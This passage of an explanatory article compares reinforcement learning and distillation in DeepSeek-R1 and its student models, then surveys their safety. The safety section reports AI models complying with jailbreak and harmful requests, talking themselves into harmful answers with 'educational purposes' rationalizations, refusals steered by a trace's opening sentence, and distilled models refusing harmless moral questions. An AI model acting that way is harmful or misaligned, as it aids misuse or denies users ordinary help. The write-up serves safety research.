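| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

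Codeforces is a programming-contest site, and Aider-Polyglot tests practical software engineering. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges which of two replies is better.

Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand cold-start traces produced Dev1 and raised the AIME score from 15.6%, measured at the start of R1-Zero's training, to 59.0%. Dev1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The RL that produced Dev2 then added 15 points on AIME and 153 points to the Codeforces rating. These gains are the best available measure of what this RL stage contributed to the model that generated the students' traces.

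Dev3 matched Dev2 in mathematics without any RL, which shows that text alone can pass on nearly all the mathematical skill. The results don't show that the student surpassed its teacher, because Dev3's lead of 4.1 points on AIME amounts to little more than one problem, and it did slightly worse on MATH-500. Dev3 may have benefited from learning only from Dev2's correct attempts. It also did much better than Dev2 on Aider-Polyglot, which DeepSeek attributes to the added software-engineering data.

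The last stage of R1's training mainly improved how much people, or models judging in their place, would like its replies. AlpacaEval rose by about 25 points and ArenaHard by about 17, while AIME rose by 1.7. R1's students missed this stage because DeepSeek had already collected their data. They also missed a 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating, which was larger than at any earlier stage in the table, although DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics marginal. Preference rewards probably didn't cause that rise, since DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

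### Does RL add ability or reliability?

All these scores measure single attempts. A model can improve on them by learning to solve new problems or by solving familiar ones more consistently. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

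A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on a single try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 rank two models differently. One model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time. The other solves each of the three half the time. The first model has higher single-attempt accuracy, 60% against 50%, but its average pass@256 is 85%, while the second's is practically 100%.

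*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue and colleagues, started the current dispute by reporting that RL improves single-attempt accuracy but gives no advantage over the base model when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, is large enough. On this view, RL makes the model more reliable at reaching solutions the base model could already find. DeepSeek, by contrast, describes R1-Zero as developing new problem-solving strategies through RL.

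Kim and colleagues studied two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. RL raised the 1.5B model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, but its pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%.

They then grouped the questions by how often the base model had solved them in 256 attempts. Of the 78 questions it had solved 65 to 128 times, 65 moved into the highest group after RL. But of the 18 it had solved only one to four times, the RL-trained model never solved three, and 11 stayed in the same group.

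Kim and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gets no training signal from a question if every answer in its group is wrong. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a question 1% of the time gives no correct answer in 92% of groups. The update then depends on easier questions, and it may make the rare correct answer to the hard question even less likely.

This explanation is plausible, but the pass@k evidence for it has limits. At pass@256, the base model solved all but 14 of the 500 questions, so RL could have added at most those 14. Zero successes in 256 attempts also shows only that a model's success rate on a problem is probably below 1.2%, not that the model can't solve it. And when $k$ is large, a model can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

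It is also unclear whether the result applies to the students' teacher. R1-Zero was several hundred times larger than these models and trained on far more varied problems. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts and 90.0% at pass@64, but DeepSeek published no AIME score for V3-Base alongside these figures.

### A teacher before and after RL

If RL only made existing solutions more common, a developer should be able to skip it and get equally good training data by sampling the base model many times and keeping the correct answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each training question, and another copy on correct answers from the RL-trained version.

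| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Base model fine-tuned on its own answers | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the RL model's answers | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| RL model | 80.9 | 74.8 |

(The scores before fine-tuning differ slightly from those in the pass@k experiment.)

This comparison nearly meets the counterfactual definition of an RL-originated behavior, because the only intended difference between the two students is whether their teacher had been through RL. The effect is 10.8 points on new questions. The design also largely avoids the problem that a teacher without RL solves fewer questions, because given 256 attempts, the base model solved 97.2% of the training questions and the RL model solved 97.1%. The base model may still have supplied fewer answers to the hardest questions.

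RL therefore made the model's answers better teaching material, even though it didn't increase the number of questions the model could eventually solve. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produced high-quality responses that were absent from the base model's output. The experiment doesn't quite prove that they were absent, because the base model may have produced a few among many less useful responses. If so, filtering for correct answers was not enough to find them.

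The RL model's answers were better than the base model's but about as long, and they contained fewer reflective words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A student can therefore inherit some of the ability that RL adds without the reflective habits associated with reasoning models. The models were small and their solutions short, so this result doesn't show how much reflection contributes to R1's much longer traces.

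### Knowledge and ways of reasoning

In Yue and colleagues' comparison, distillation raised a student above its base model even at large values of $k$, which RL on the student apparently can't do. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a teacher's traces contain knowledge as well as ways of reasoning, and they tried to separate the two.

QwQ-32B wrote solutions to training questions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. These solutions were expected to teach the small model how to reason without teaching it new mathematics. The resulting student was compared with its base model and with R1's 1.5B student, which also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

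On AIME 2025, R1's student solved 21 problems within 256 attempts (a pass@256 of 70.0%), and the base model solved 17 (56.7%). Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not improve its score. QwQ's student did better than the base model on single attempts, scoring 68% on MATH-500 compared with 60%, but its advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Like the RL model, it also failed to solve some problems that the base model had solved only rarely. Of the 18 MATH-500 questions that the base model had solved one to four times, QwQ's student failed seven in all 256 attempts, while R1's student failed only two.

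Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it introduces new knowledge. If so, that knowledge would probably come from the teacher's pretraining, since RL with a right-or-wrong reward gives the teacher few new facts. The teacher's RL would explain the student's more reliable reasoning.

But they inferred the role of knowledge rather than measuring it. The student distilled from QwQ trained on at most 30,000 traces, while the one distilled from R1 trained on about 800,000, covering a much wider range of problems. More practice with difficult reasoning could also have produced the higher pass@256. A theorem new to the student is clearly knowledge, but a new trick for counting cases is harder to classify.

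RL can also affect how well a model uses the knowledge it already has. Dev1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and Dev2 scored 28.2%, although the RL between them rewarded correct solutions to reasoning problems. The facts were presumably in the model already, so a trace from Dev2 could give a student facts from pretraining that the teacher would have recalled less often without RL.

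In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that students can learn from something other than solutions. They used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers. For each teacher, they compared training on 25,000 problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts with training on 25,000 it had failed in all four. Students trained on either set reached nearly the same average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Training on simple grade-school problems still gave more than 80% of the usual improvement.

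A teacher can evidently identify a good next step in a problem it can't solve. Some of the "unsolved" problems may have been ones the teacher could sometimes solve, because a teacher with a 20% chance of success fails four times in a row 41% of the time. The experiment measured only average accuracy, so it doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' claim about pass@k.

R1's students had no access to this kind of lesson, because DeepSeek's filter kept out every problem that Dev2 never solved.

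### Written reasoning from one teacher

The experiments so far compare different teachers or problems. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, kept both the same and varied only whether the teacher reasoned in writing. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. It answered every prompt with the mode on and with it off, and Boizard and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on one set of answers or the other.

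They used a general collection of 1.3 million examples and a mathematical one of 300,000. These are the students' average scores on mathematics problems that require a written answer rather than a choice from a list:

| Student size | General data, reasoning off | General data, reasoning on | Math data, reasoning off | Math data, reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
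| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.3 | 81.3 |

With general data, a 3B student trained on reasoning traces outscored a 14B student trained on ordinary answers. Most students therefore benefit more from the teacher's written reasoning than from its ordinary answers alone. Part of the benefit may come from better answers, because a teacher usually makes fewer mistakes when it reasons first.

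The study tests the format of the training data, so it can't show what the teacher's RL contributed. Both modes used the same weights, which had already been through RL. If RL also improved the teacher's ordinary answers, the comparison would leave out that improvement.

Traces also required more computation because they were 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers. When Boizard and colleagues matched training computation, a larger model trained on ordinary answers was usually the better choice. On written mathematics problems, for example, a 7B student trained without traces performed about as well as a 1.5B student trained with them, and the 1.5B student took 1.6 times as much computation to train. On open-ended tasks, traces could be worth the extra computation for students of 7B and above. Developers could get most of the benefit by training on ordinary answers first and using traces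 for only the last 25% to 50% of the examples.

### Teachers without reasoning training

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) examines whether long solutions work as training data when they don't come from a reasoning model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues collected solutions to 50 competition problems from a chat model and from people, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on them, and tested it on 256 problems from two mathematics competitions.

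| Source of the solutions | Examples | Average tokens | Single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% |
| The chat model's solutions, edited to add reflection | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4% |
| People, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% |
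| People, fourth version, edited by the chat model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% |

A student trained on just 20 traces from QwQ scored 17.1%, beating Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialized model more than twice its size, which scored 11.7%. Training on nearly 5,000 solutions from the chat model only brought the student to about that level. QwQ and the chat model are the same size and belong to the same family, so model size can't explain the result.

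The chat model's solutions were much shorter, but the human ones were not. Du and colleagues asked the volunteers, who were experienced in mathematics competitions, to write down their thinking in detail. In later versions, the volunteers added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles and worked through simple cases first, but none of this helped. In contrast, QwQ's traces worked even when the researchers varied their length, correctness and use of reasoning keywords.

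These results suggest that not every long trace is good training material, and that adding expressions of doubt to a finished solution can't replace reasoning in which doubt changes the next step. Du and colleagues suspect that people write their solutions after finding the answer, so the text reconstructs their thinking. A reasoning model's text shows intermediate results as they emerge, which is probably more useful to a student that has to produce its answer one token at a time.

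RL is a likely reason QwQ writes this way, but the experiment doesn't establish it. QwQ's developers may also have used supervised reasoning data, and Du and colleagues had no version of QwQ from before its RL. They also think carefully written human solutions might still work. Fifty solutions by volunteers are a small sample of what people can write, and text by another language model may be easier for a student to imitate.

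### How close the teacher is to the student

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Li and colleagues compared two teachers for R1's 7B student. The first was Polaris-7B, which other researchers had made by giving that student further RL. Li and colleagues call this teacher "same-origin" because it comes from the same base model as the student. The second, Light-R1-14B, had a different base model and scored higher in mathematics. Polaris-7B still produced the better student, which came close to its teacher's level, while the student of Light-R1-14B stayed well below its teacher.

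The difference was larger on tasks outside the training data. Training only on English mathematics problems with a same-origin teacher also improved the student on Chinese problems, chains of several problems and programming. With Light-R1-14B as the teacher, the student barely improved on the chains of problems. Li and colleagues found that, during training, the student's 16 most probable next tokens increasingly matched those of a same-origin teacher but not those of an unrelated one, which may explain the difference.

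Polaris-7B is the student plus an additional RL stage, so that stage accounts for the gap between the two models, and distillation closed most of it. Similarly, the base model in Kim and colleagues' experiment nearly matched its RL-trained version after learning from that version's answers. Dev3 is a third example, since it shares V3-Base with Dev2. Skills from RL seem to transfer almost completely when teacher and student have the same base model.

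Students may also come close to teachers trained without RL. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues replaced the RL teacher, Polaris-7B, with Light-R1-7B, an SFT model built from the same student, and the student again came close to its teacher. The student's token preferences did move closer to the teacher's with the RL teacher than with the SFT one. Li and colleagues add that in large-scale training they often see students fail to fully match an SFT teacher.

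None of R1's six released students shared their teacher's base model. If the pattern also holds for fine-tuning on written traces, they inherited less of the teacher's ability than Dev3 did, and size is only part of the reason. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) is consistent with this but can't confirm it. It compared students fine-tuned on traces from three reasoning models, R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and AM-Thinking-v1. The student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored highest on every test and had the lowest training loss, which means its teacher's text was the easiest to predict.

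### Limits set by the student

The same 800,000 samples produced students with very different abilities. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* include a majority vote, which takes the most common of 64 answers to each problem:

| Student | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
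| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

On AIME, the 32B student scored 17 points higher than the 7B student on single attempts, but the two scored the same with majority voting. The 7B student could solve almost as many of the problems, but less reliably. Majority voting helped the 1.5B student almost as much as the 7B student, but the 1.5B student's most common answer was still wrong on nearly half the problems.

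The starting model also affects which skills improve. The Llama 70B student did better than the Qwen 32B student on graduate-level science questions but slightly worse on single attempts at AIME. Science questions depend more on factual knowledge, and a larger base model can store more of it. The 7B Qwen student beat the 8B Llama student on AIME, probably partly because of Qwen's extra mathematics training. The 8B Llama student did slightly better on programming problems.

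Small students need more traces as well. Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with 7B and 14B models, but the handful of traces that had greatly improved the 32B model did not do the same for these. R1's 7B and 14B students reason well after training on 800,000 samples, so models of that size can learn to reason, but apparently not from a few demonstrations.

Training on reasoning traces can harm the smallest models. When Boizard and colleagues trained a 0.5B student on mathematical data, it scored lower on mathematics with traces than with ordinary answers. On general open-ended questions, it scored 31.8 with ordinary answers and 8.2 with traces, while the 14B student scored only 1.6 points lower with traces. Ordinary answers to the same mathematical prompts did not cause this damage, so the researchers attribute it to the reasoning format rather than to the narrow subject matter.

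## Safety weaknesses

R1 gives unsafe answers more often than V3, the chat model built on the same base. In DeepSeek's safety tests without external filters, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of questions and R1 to 25.2%. With jailbreak prompts, which surround a harmful request with text meant to stop the model from refusing, the rates rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1.

An outside test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania produced an even higher figure, with all 50 harmful prompts tried on R1 succeeding. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites this result.

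The figures for R1 and V3 do not by themselves show that RL made R1 less safe or that its students inherited the weakness.

### What R1 and V3 can show

Pretraining can't explain the gap, because both models started from V3-Base. The cause must lie in post-training, but each model had its own SFT and RL, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one step. R1's weakness could also reflect something that V3's post-training did better.

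RL is only one possible cause of R1's safety weaknesses. The final RL round rewarded harmless answers, which should have made the model safer. The SFT before it consisted mostly of mathematics and code, which give a model almost no practice in refusing. R1 also reasons at length before it answers, while V3 usually doesn't, and the reasoning may give a jailbreak prompt more text in which to take effect.

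Safety scores for the intermediate checkpoints would help narrow this down, but DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results include no safety test. Outside researchers could compare V3-Base with R1-Zero, which differ only in R1-Zero's RL training. That comparison would be difficult, though, because a base model may respond to a harmful request by continuing the text, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

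DeepSeek collected the students' training data before it began using R1's harmlessness reward, so the published rates for R1 don't describe Dev2, the model that wrote most of the students' traces.

### Less safe than which model?

Whether a student has lost safety depends on which model it is compared with. All of R1's students except the 70B one started from base models that had no separate stage of refusal training, so they had less safety to lose than a finished chat model.

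Zhang, Lei and colleagues, who work for the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested all six students in Chinese. They used CHiSafetyBench, which covers discrimination, violations of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the requirements for certain services. It produces four scores:

- *Recognition* is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about which content is risky.
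- *Refusal* is the share of risky questions that the model declines to answer.
- *Responsibility* is the share that it handles responsibly, with positive guidance for the user.
- *Harm* is the share of its answers that are harmful, so a lower score is better.

For comparison, they ran the instruction-trained version of each student's starting model. The table gives that model's score first and the student's second, in percent:

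| Student | Recognition | Refusal | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
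| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |
| Average | 76.2 → 74.0 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 55.6 → 50.7 | 5.6 → 3.1 |

On average, the students did worse on the first three measures but gave fewer harmful answers. Refusals and harmful answers can both decrease because a model can answer a risky question harmlessly. More than a third of the students' answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The 1.5B student accounts for more than half of the reduction in harmful answers, while the 14B and 32B students gave a few harmful answers and their comparison models gave none.

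Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally damages safety, but five of the students were trained from base models, not from the instruction-trained models they are compared with. The table shows how much safety a user gives up by choosing the 32B student over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It can't show how training on the traces affected the safety of Qwen2.5-32B, because nobody tested that base model.

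Only the 70B student allows a direct before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek trained it from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After distillation, refusals and responsible answers became slightly more common and harmful answers half as common, while recognition fell by about five points. On discrimination questions, however, refusals fell from 25.9% to 19.8%. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suspect that the Llama models improved because they had seen little Chinese in pretraining and the 800,000 samples contain a good deal of it. If so, the 70B student may have become better at Chinese rather than more cautious, and the same questions in English could give a different result.

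Zhang, Lei and colleagues report averages with and without R1, from which R1's own scores can be calculated. It refused about 68% of the risky questions and gave harmful answers to about 0.7%, so it was safer than its average student on both measures. Its recognition score was about 71%, lower than those of the four largest students. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the students simply inherited their teacher's level of safety. Part of the recognition score concerns political subjects such as separatism, so it also reflects what counts as risky under Chinese rules.

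### Mathematics with and without traces

A cleaner experiment starts from a base model and changes only whether the training examples include reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, write a trace for each of 20,480 mathematics questions, and kept only traces with correct answers. They made a second dataset by deleting the thinking from every example, which left the step-by-step summary and the answer. The questions, the final solutions and the number of training steps were the same in both versions, and neither contained a harmful request or a refusal.

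Ren and colleagues trained copies of a base model on the two datasets for eight epochs, then gave them 300 harmful instructions from ten prohibited categories. GPT-4.1 scored each final answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, without seeing the thinking. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, along with its scores on two ordinary tests:

| Training | Successful attacks | Responses with self-justification | AIME 2024 | Quality of open-ended answers |
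|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% | 14.7% | 0.53 |
| Mathematics without traces | 23.3% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 2.11 |
| Mathematics with traces | 53.7% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 1.42 |

Training without traces led to ten more successful attacks out of 300, which could easily be chance, since each model answered each instruction once. Training with traces led to 101 more. Two other base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base, also showed a large rise after training with traces and a much smaller one after training without them.

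The design rules out several simple explanations. Both groups studied the same math problems, so the subject can't be responsible. Both also saw answers to all 20,480 questions, so if this taught them to answer every question, it would have affected them equally. Better writing alone doesn't explain why the model trained on traces succeeded in being harmful, because a reward model gave higher ratings to the open-ended answers of the model trained without traces.

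Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the procedures in the traces, such as exploring alternatives and persisting after a setback. The experiment doesn't quite isolate those procedures, because traces are also much longer than summaries. The group trained on traces therefore received far more text and probably moved further from the base model. The extra text would also have given any hidden traits that text can carry from teacher to student more chance to transfer. A third group, trained on equally long mathematical text without exploration, would help separate these possibilities.

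The untrained model's 20% is evidence that a base model can already have some tendency to refuse. Qwen3-14B-Base had no separate stage of refusal training, yet it often answered harmful instructions with a short refusal, presumably because its pretraining text contained refusals by other models. R1's students, even those built on base models, may likewise have started with some tendency to refuse and could have lost part of it.

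### Talking itself into an answer

After training on traces, the models typically began with a warning and then gave a reason to continue. A model might write that a request was illegal, then reason that the user could want the information "for educational purposes", and then give a detailed answer with caveats. Ren and colleagues call this self-rationalization. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same behavior in other reasoning models after training on harmless tasks such as mathematics.

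Ren and colleagues counted it using a fixed list of phrases covering educational or hypothetical framing, legal and ethical caveats, changes of direction, acceptance of the user's goal and arguments with oneself. A response counted if its thinking contained more than two of these phrases. Longer traces are therefore more likely to be counted, and a good refusal can also include a legal caveat.

Across the checkpoints saved during training on traces, the share of responses with self-rationalization and the share of successful attacks rose and fell almost together (correlation 0.98). Training without traces showed no such relationship. The correlation is only limited evidence of a causal link, because two quantities that both change during a training run are often correlated. By the end of training without traces, self-rationalization had risen about fivefold, from 6.3% to 31.0%, while successful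 attacks hardly changed, which is also evidence against self-rationalization simply causing attacks to succeed. It may be a sign of whatever weakens the refusal, rather than the cause.

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that long traces teach a model to work around obstacles, which would explain both the better mathematics and the weaker refusals. A model that learns to work around a failed method in a competition problem may also work around its own tendency to refuse a harmful request, since a long stretch of thinking gives it time to find a way. Their phrase counts don't show what happens inside the model.

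More training did not solve the problem. The model's reasoning scores dipped early and then recovered, but attack success ended at 53.7%, above the 44.8% average across checkpoints. Dropping the traces would have prevented most of the damage to refusals, but also nearly all the improvement on AIME.

### What remains for the teacher's RL to explain

A student can therefore become easier to misuse even if its training data contains no unsafe examples and its teacher is safe. If a developer replaced R1 with a teacher that refused every harmful request and collected the same kind of mathematics traces from it, the resulting student might be just as easy to misuse.

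The teacher's RL could still matter if it is the main reason reasoning models write longer traces than chat models. Students of a teacher without RL would then learn from shorter, less exploratory text and might keep more of their refusals. In that case, the safety weakness in students of an RL-trained teacher would meet the definition of an RL-originated behavior, even though the teacher passed on nothing dangerous in itself.

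Ren and colleagues did not test this, since all the traces in their comparison came from a finished reasoning model. Researchers could start with Du and colleagues' solutions, which came from people, a chat model and the reasoning model QwQ, and measure whether students trained on each kind still refuse harmful requests. If the human solutions weakened refusals as much as QwQ's, length would be the likelier cause. However, there are very few human solutions, and a student may need far more text before its refusals change.

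A teacher's attitudes may still pass to its students through harmless text. Tang and Yen's students made different choices about risk after training only on correct answers to science questions, but the researchers had deliberately trained the teachers to take different attitudes to harm. For R1's students, training on ordinary mathematics traces is enough to explain at least some of the loss of safety, so evidence of a cause specific to R1 would have to show an effect beyond that.

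The size of that ordinary effect in R1's students is uncertain, because Ren and colleagues used traces from Qwen3-32B, not R1, for their safety comparison. The general samples among the 800,000 may also have taught R1's students some caution.

### Refusals that depend on the first sentence

If traces weaken refusals, whether a model refuses should depend on what it writes while it thinks. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on four models: R1's Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five traces per request, and sampled five final answers after each trace. An automatic evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

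Suppose that every answer following one trace scores 0 and every answer following another scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the scores but 0 within each trace, because the trace determines the score. In all four models, fixing the trace greatly reduced the variation in scores for many requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003.

Yamaguchi and colleagues next looked for when the outcome is settled. They selected requests whose traces led to opposite results, cut each trace off after every sentence, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In R1's Llama 8B student, most of the uncertainty disappeared early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the whole trace.

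The wording of that first sentence can matter a great deal. For one request about a crime, the researchers supplied different openings and sampled 15 continuations of each:

| How the trace opens | Llama 8B student | Qwen 7B student |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model is trying to work out how someone might commit the crime | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Someone is asking the model how to commit the crime | 0.00 | 0.13 |
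| The model is trying to work out how to teach someone to commit the crime | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The openings came from the Llama student's traces, but they had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned the association from their shared teacher, R1. The team did not test R1 or try the Qwen student's openings on the Llama student.

The association may come from the training data. DeepSeek's published mathematics sample opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", which is close to the opening that led to compliance. In the students' mathematics data, a trace that starts this way ends with an answer, because DeepSeek discarded the failures. A student that opens a harmful request in the same manner may continue as it would with a mathematics problem. An opening that mentions someone asking presents the task as another person's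 request rather than the model's own problem. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, however, because the opening in the last row of the table also has the model trying to work something out, and the Llama student usually refused.

If the explanation is right, RL played a limited part in this weakness. The chatty first-person openings come in large part from DeepSeek's cold-start editors. The filter for correct answers accounts for the rest of the weakness, because it removed traces in which the model set out to solve something but did not answer correctly.

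OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B differently, using deliberative alignment, which first fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning about written safety rules and then applies RL with a judge that has access to those rules. This gave the model practice in using its reasoning to decide whether to answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the students may have learned the form of deliberation without all of its function. That fits the finding by Aneesh and colleagues that a student could produce phrases of doubt without learning when to revise an answer.

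The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't show that RL makes refusals more thoughtful and distillation makes them shallow. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the students, has a different design and, unlike them, received explicit safety training. A student distilled from traces that reason about safety rules might behave much more like GPT-OSS-20B. The pattern also comes from only 32 requests per model, chosen because their outcomes varied from trace to trace, so it may not hold for requests that a model always refuses or always answers.

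### Different routes to a reasoning model

So far, "safety" has covered only harmful requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined a wider set of behaviors and asked whether they depend on how a reasoning model is trained. They grouped reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters by training method: SFT on traces, RL with GRPO or a similar algorithm, and distillation from a stronger teacher. They compared each group with ordinary instruction-trained models and scored only the final answers.

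| Measure (%) | Instruction-trained | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
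| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The distilled models came closest to the instruction-trained models on toxicity and did better than them on privacy. When a prompt contained people's personal details along with examples of disclosing such details, the distilled models leaked them in 49.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-trained models. When the examples showed refusals instead, the rates were 5.1% and 22.4%.

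On other measures, the distilled models did worse than the baseline. They gave stereotyped answers at least twice as often and refused nearly a third of harmless moral questions. In a test with adversarial prompts, the attack success rate rose from about 20% to 80%. The models also should have declined questions about events after their training data ended, but they declined only 8.2% of them.

These models refused more in some situations and less in others, so they did not become less cautious overall. A student can protect a credit-card number and refuse to answer a simple moral question, but then comply with an adversarial request. A single unsafe trait inherited from the teacher would not explain that combination.

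The comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of RL from that of distillation, because the groups overlap. DeepSeek trained its students by SFT on traces, so the "SFT" and "distillation" groups share a training method and differ in things such as the teacher, the questions and the amount of data. The GRPO group includes DeepScaleR, which had learned from full reasoning traces before its RL, so its tendency to stereotype could come from either stage. Comparing it with its checkpoint from just before RL would be a better test.

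For some measurements, Kini and colleagues compared R1's 1.5B student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although DeepSeek had trained the student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. As in the Chinese study, some of the differences between the two models may therefore have existed before distillation.

Kini and colleagues propose that a model loses good behavior as it drifts away from the instruction-trained version. To measure drift, they collect the reasoning model's answers to $N$ prompts. They then average how much higher the log-probability of each answer $y_i$ to its prompt $x_i$ is under the reasoning model, $P$, than under the instruction-trained model, $Q$:

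$$\text{drift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log P(y_i\mid x_i)-\log Q(y_i\mid x_i)\big)$$

The SFT model had the largest drift and many of the worst scores. But on the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, R1's 1.5B student drifted slightly further than DeepScaleR (357 compared with 346), even though the distilled group was less toxic than the GRPO group. The measure also grows with answer length. An average difference of 0.2 per token adds up to 20 over 100 tokens and 400 over 2,000. Drift may be a useful warning that something has changed, but it can't show what changed or whether the change is harmful.

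### Repairing the students

If the students' weak refusals were an inseparable part of the reasoning they inherited, fixing one should damage the other. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all six students, and R1 itself, on about 50,000 further examples. Some dealt with risky subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights, and others were ordinary reasoning traces, included so that the models would not lose their problem-solving ability. The students' average scores on the Chinese test improved on every measure:

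| | Recognition | Refusal | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-trained models | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Students | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Students after repair | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

The repaired students also outscored the instruction-trained models on average. (For all seven models together, the text of the study claims that refusals rose by 18.39 points, but the averages it reports, 60.54% and 68.93%, differ by 8.39.)

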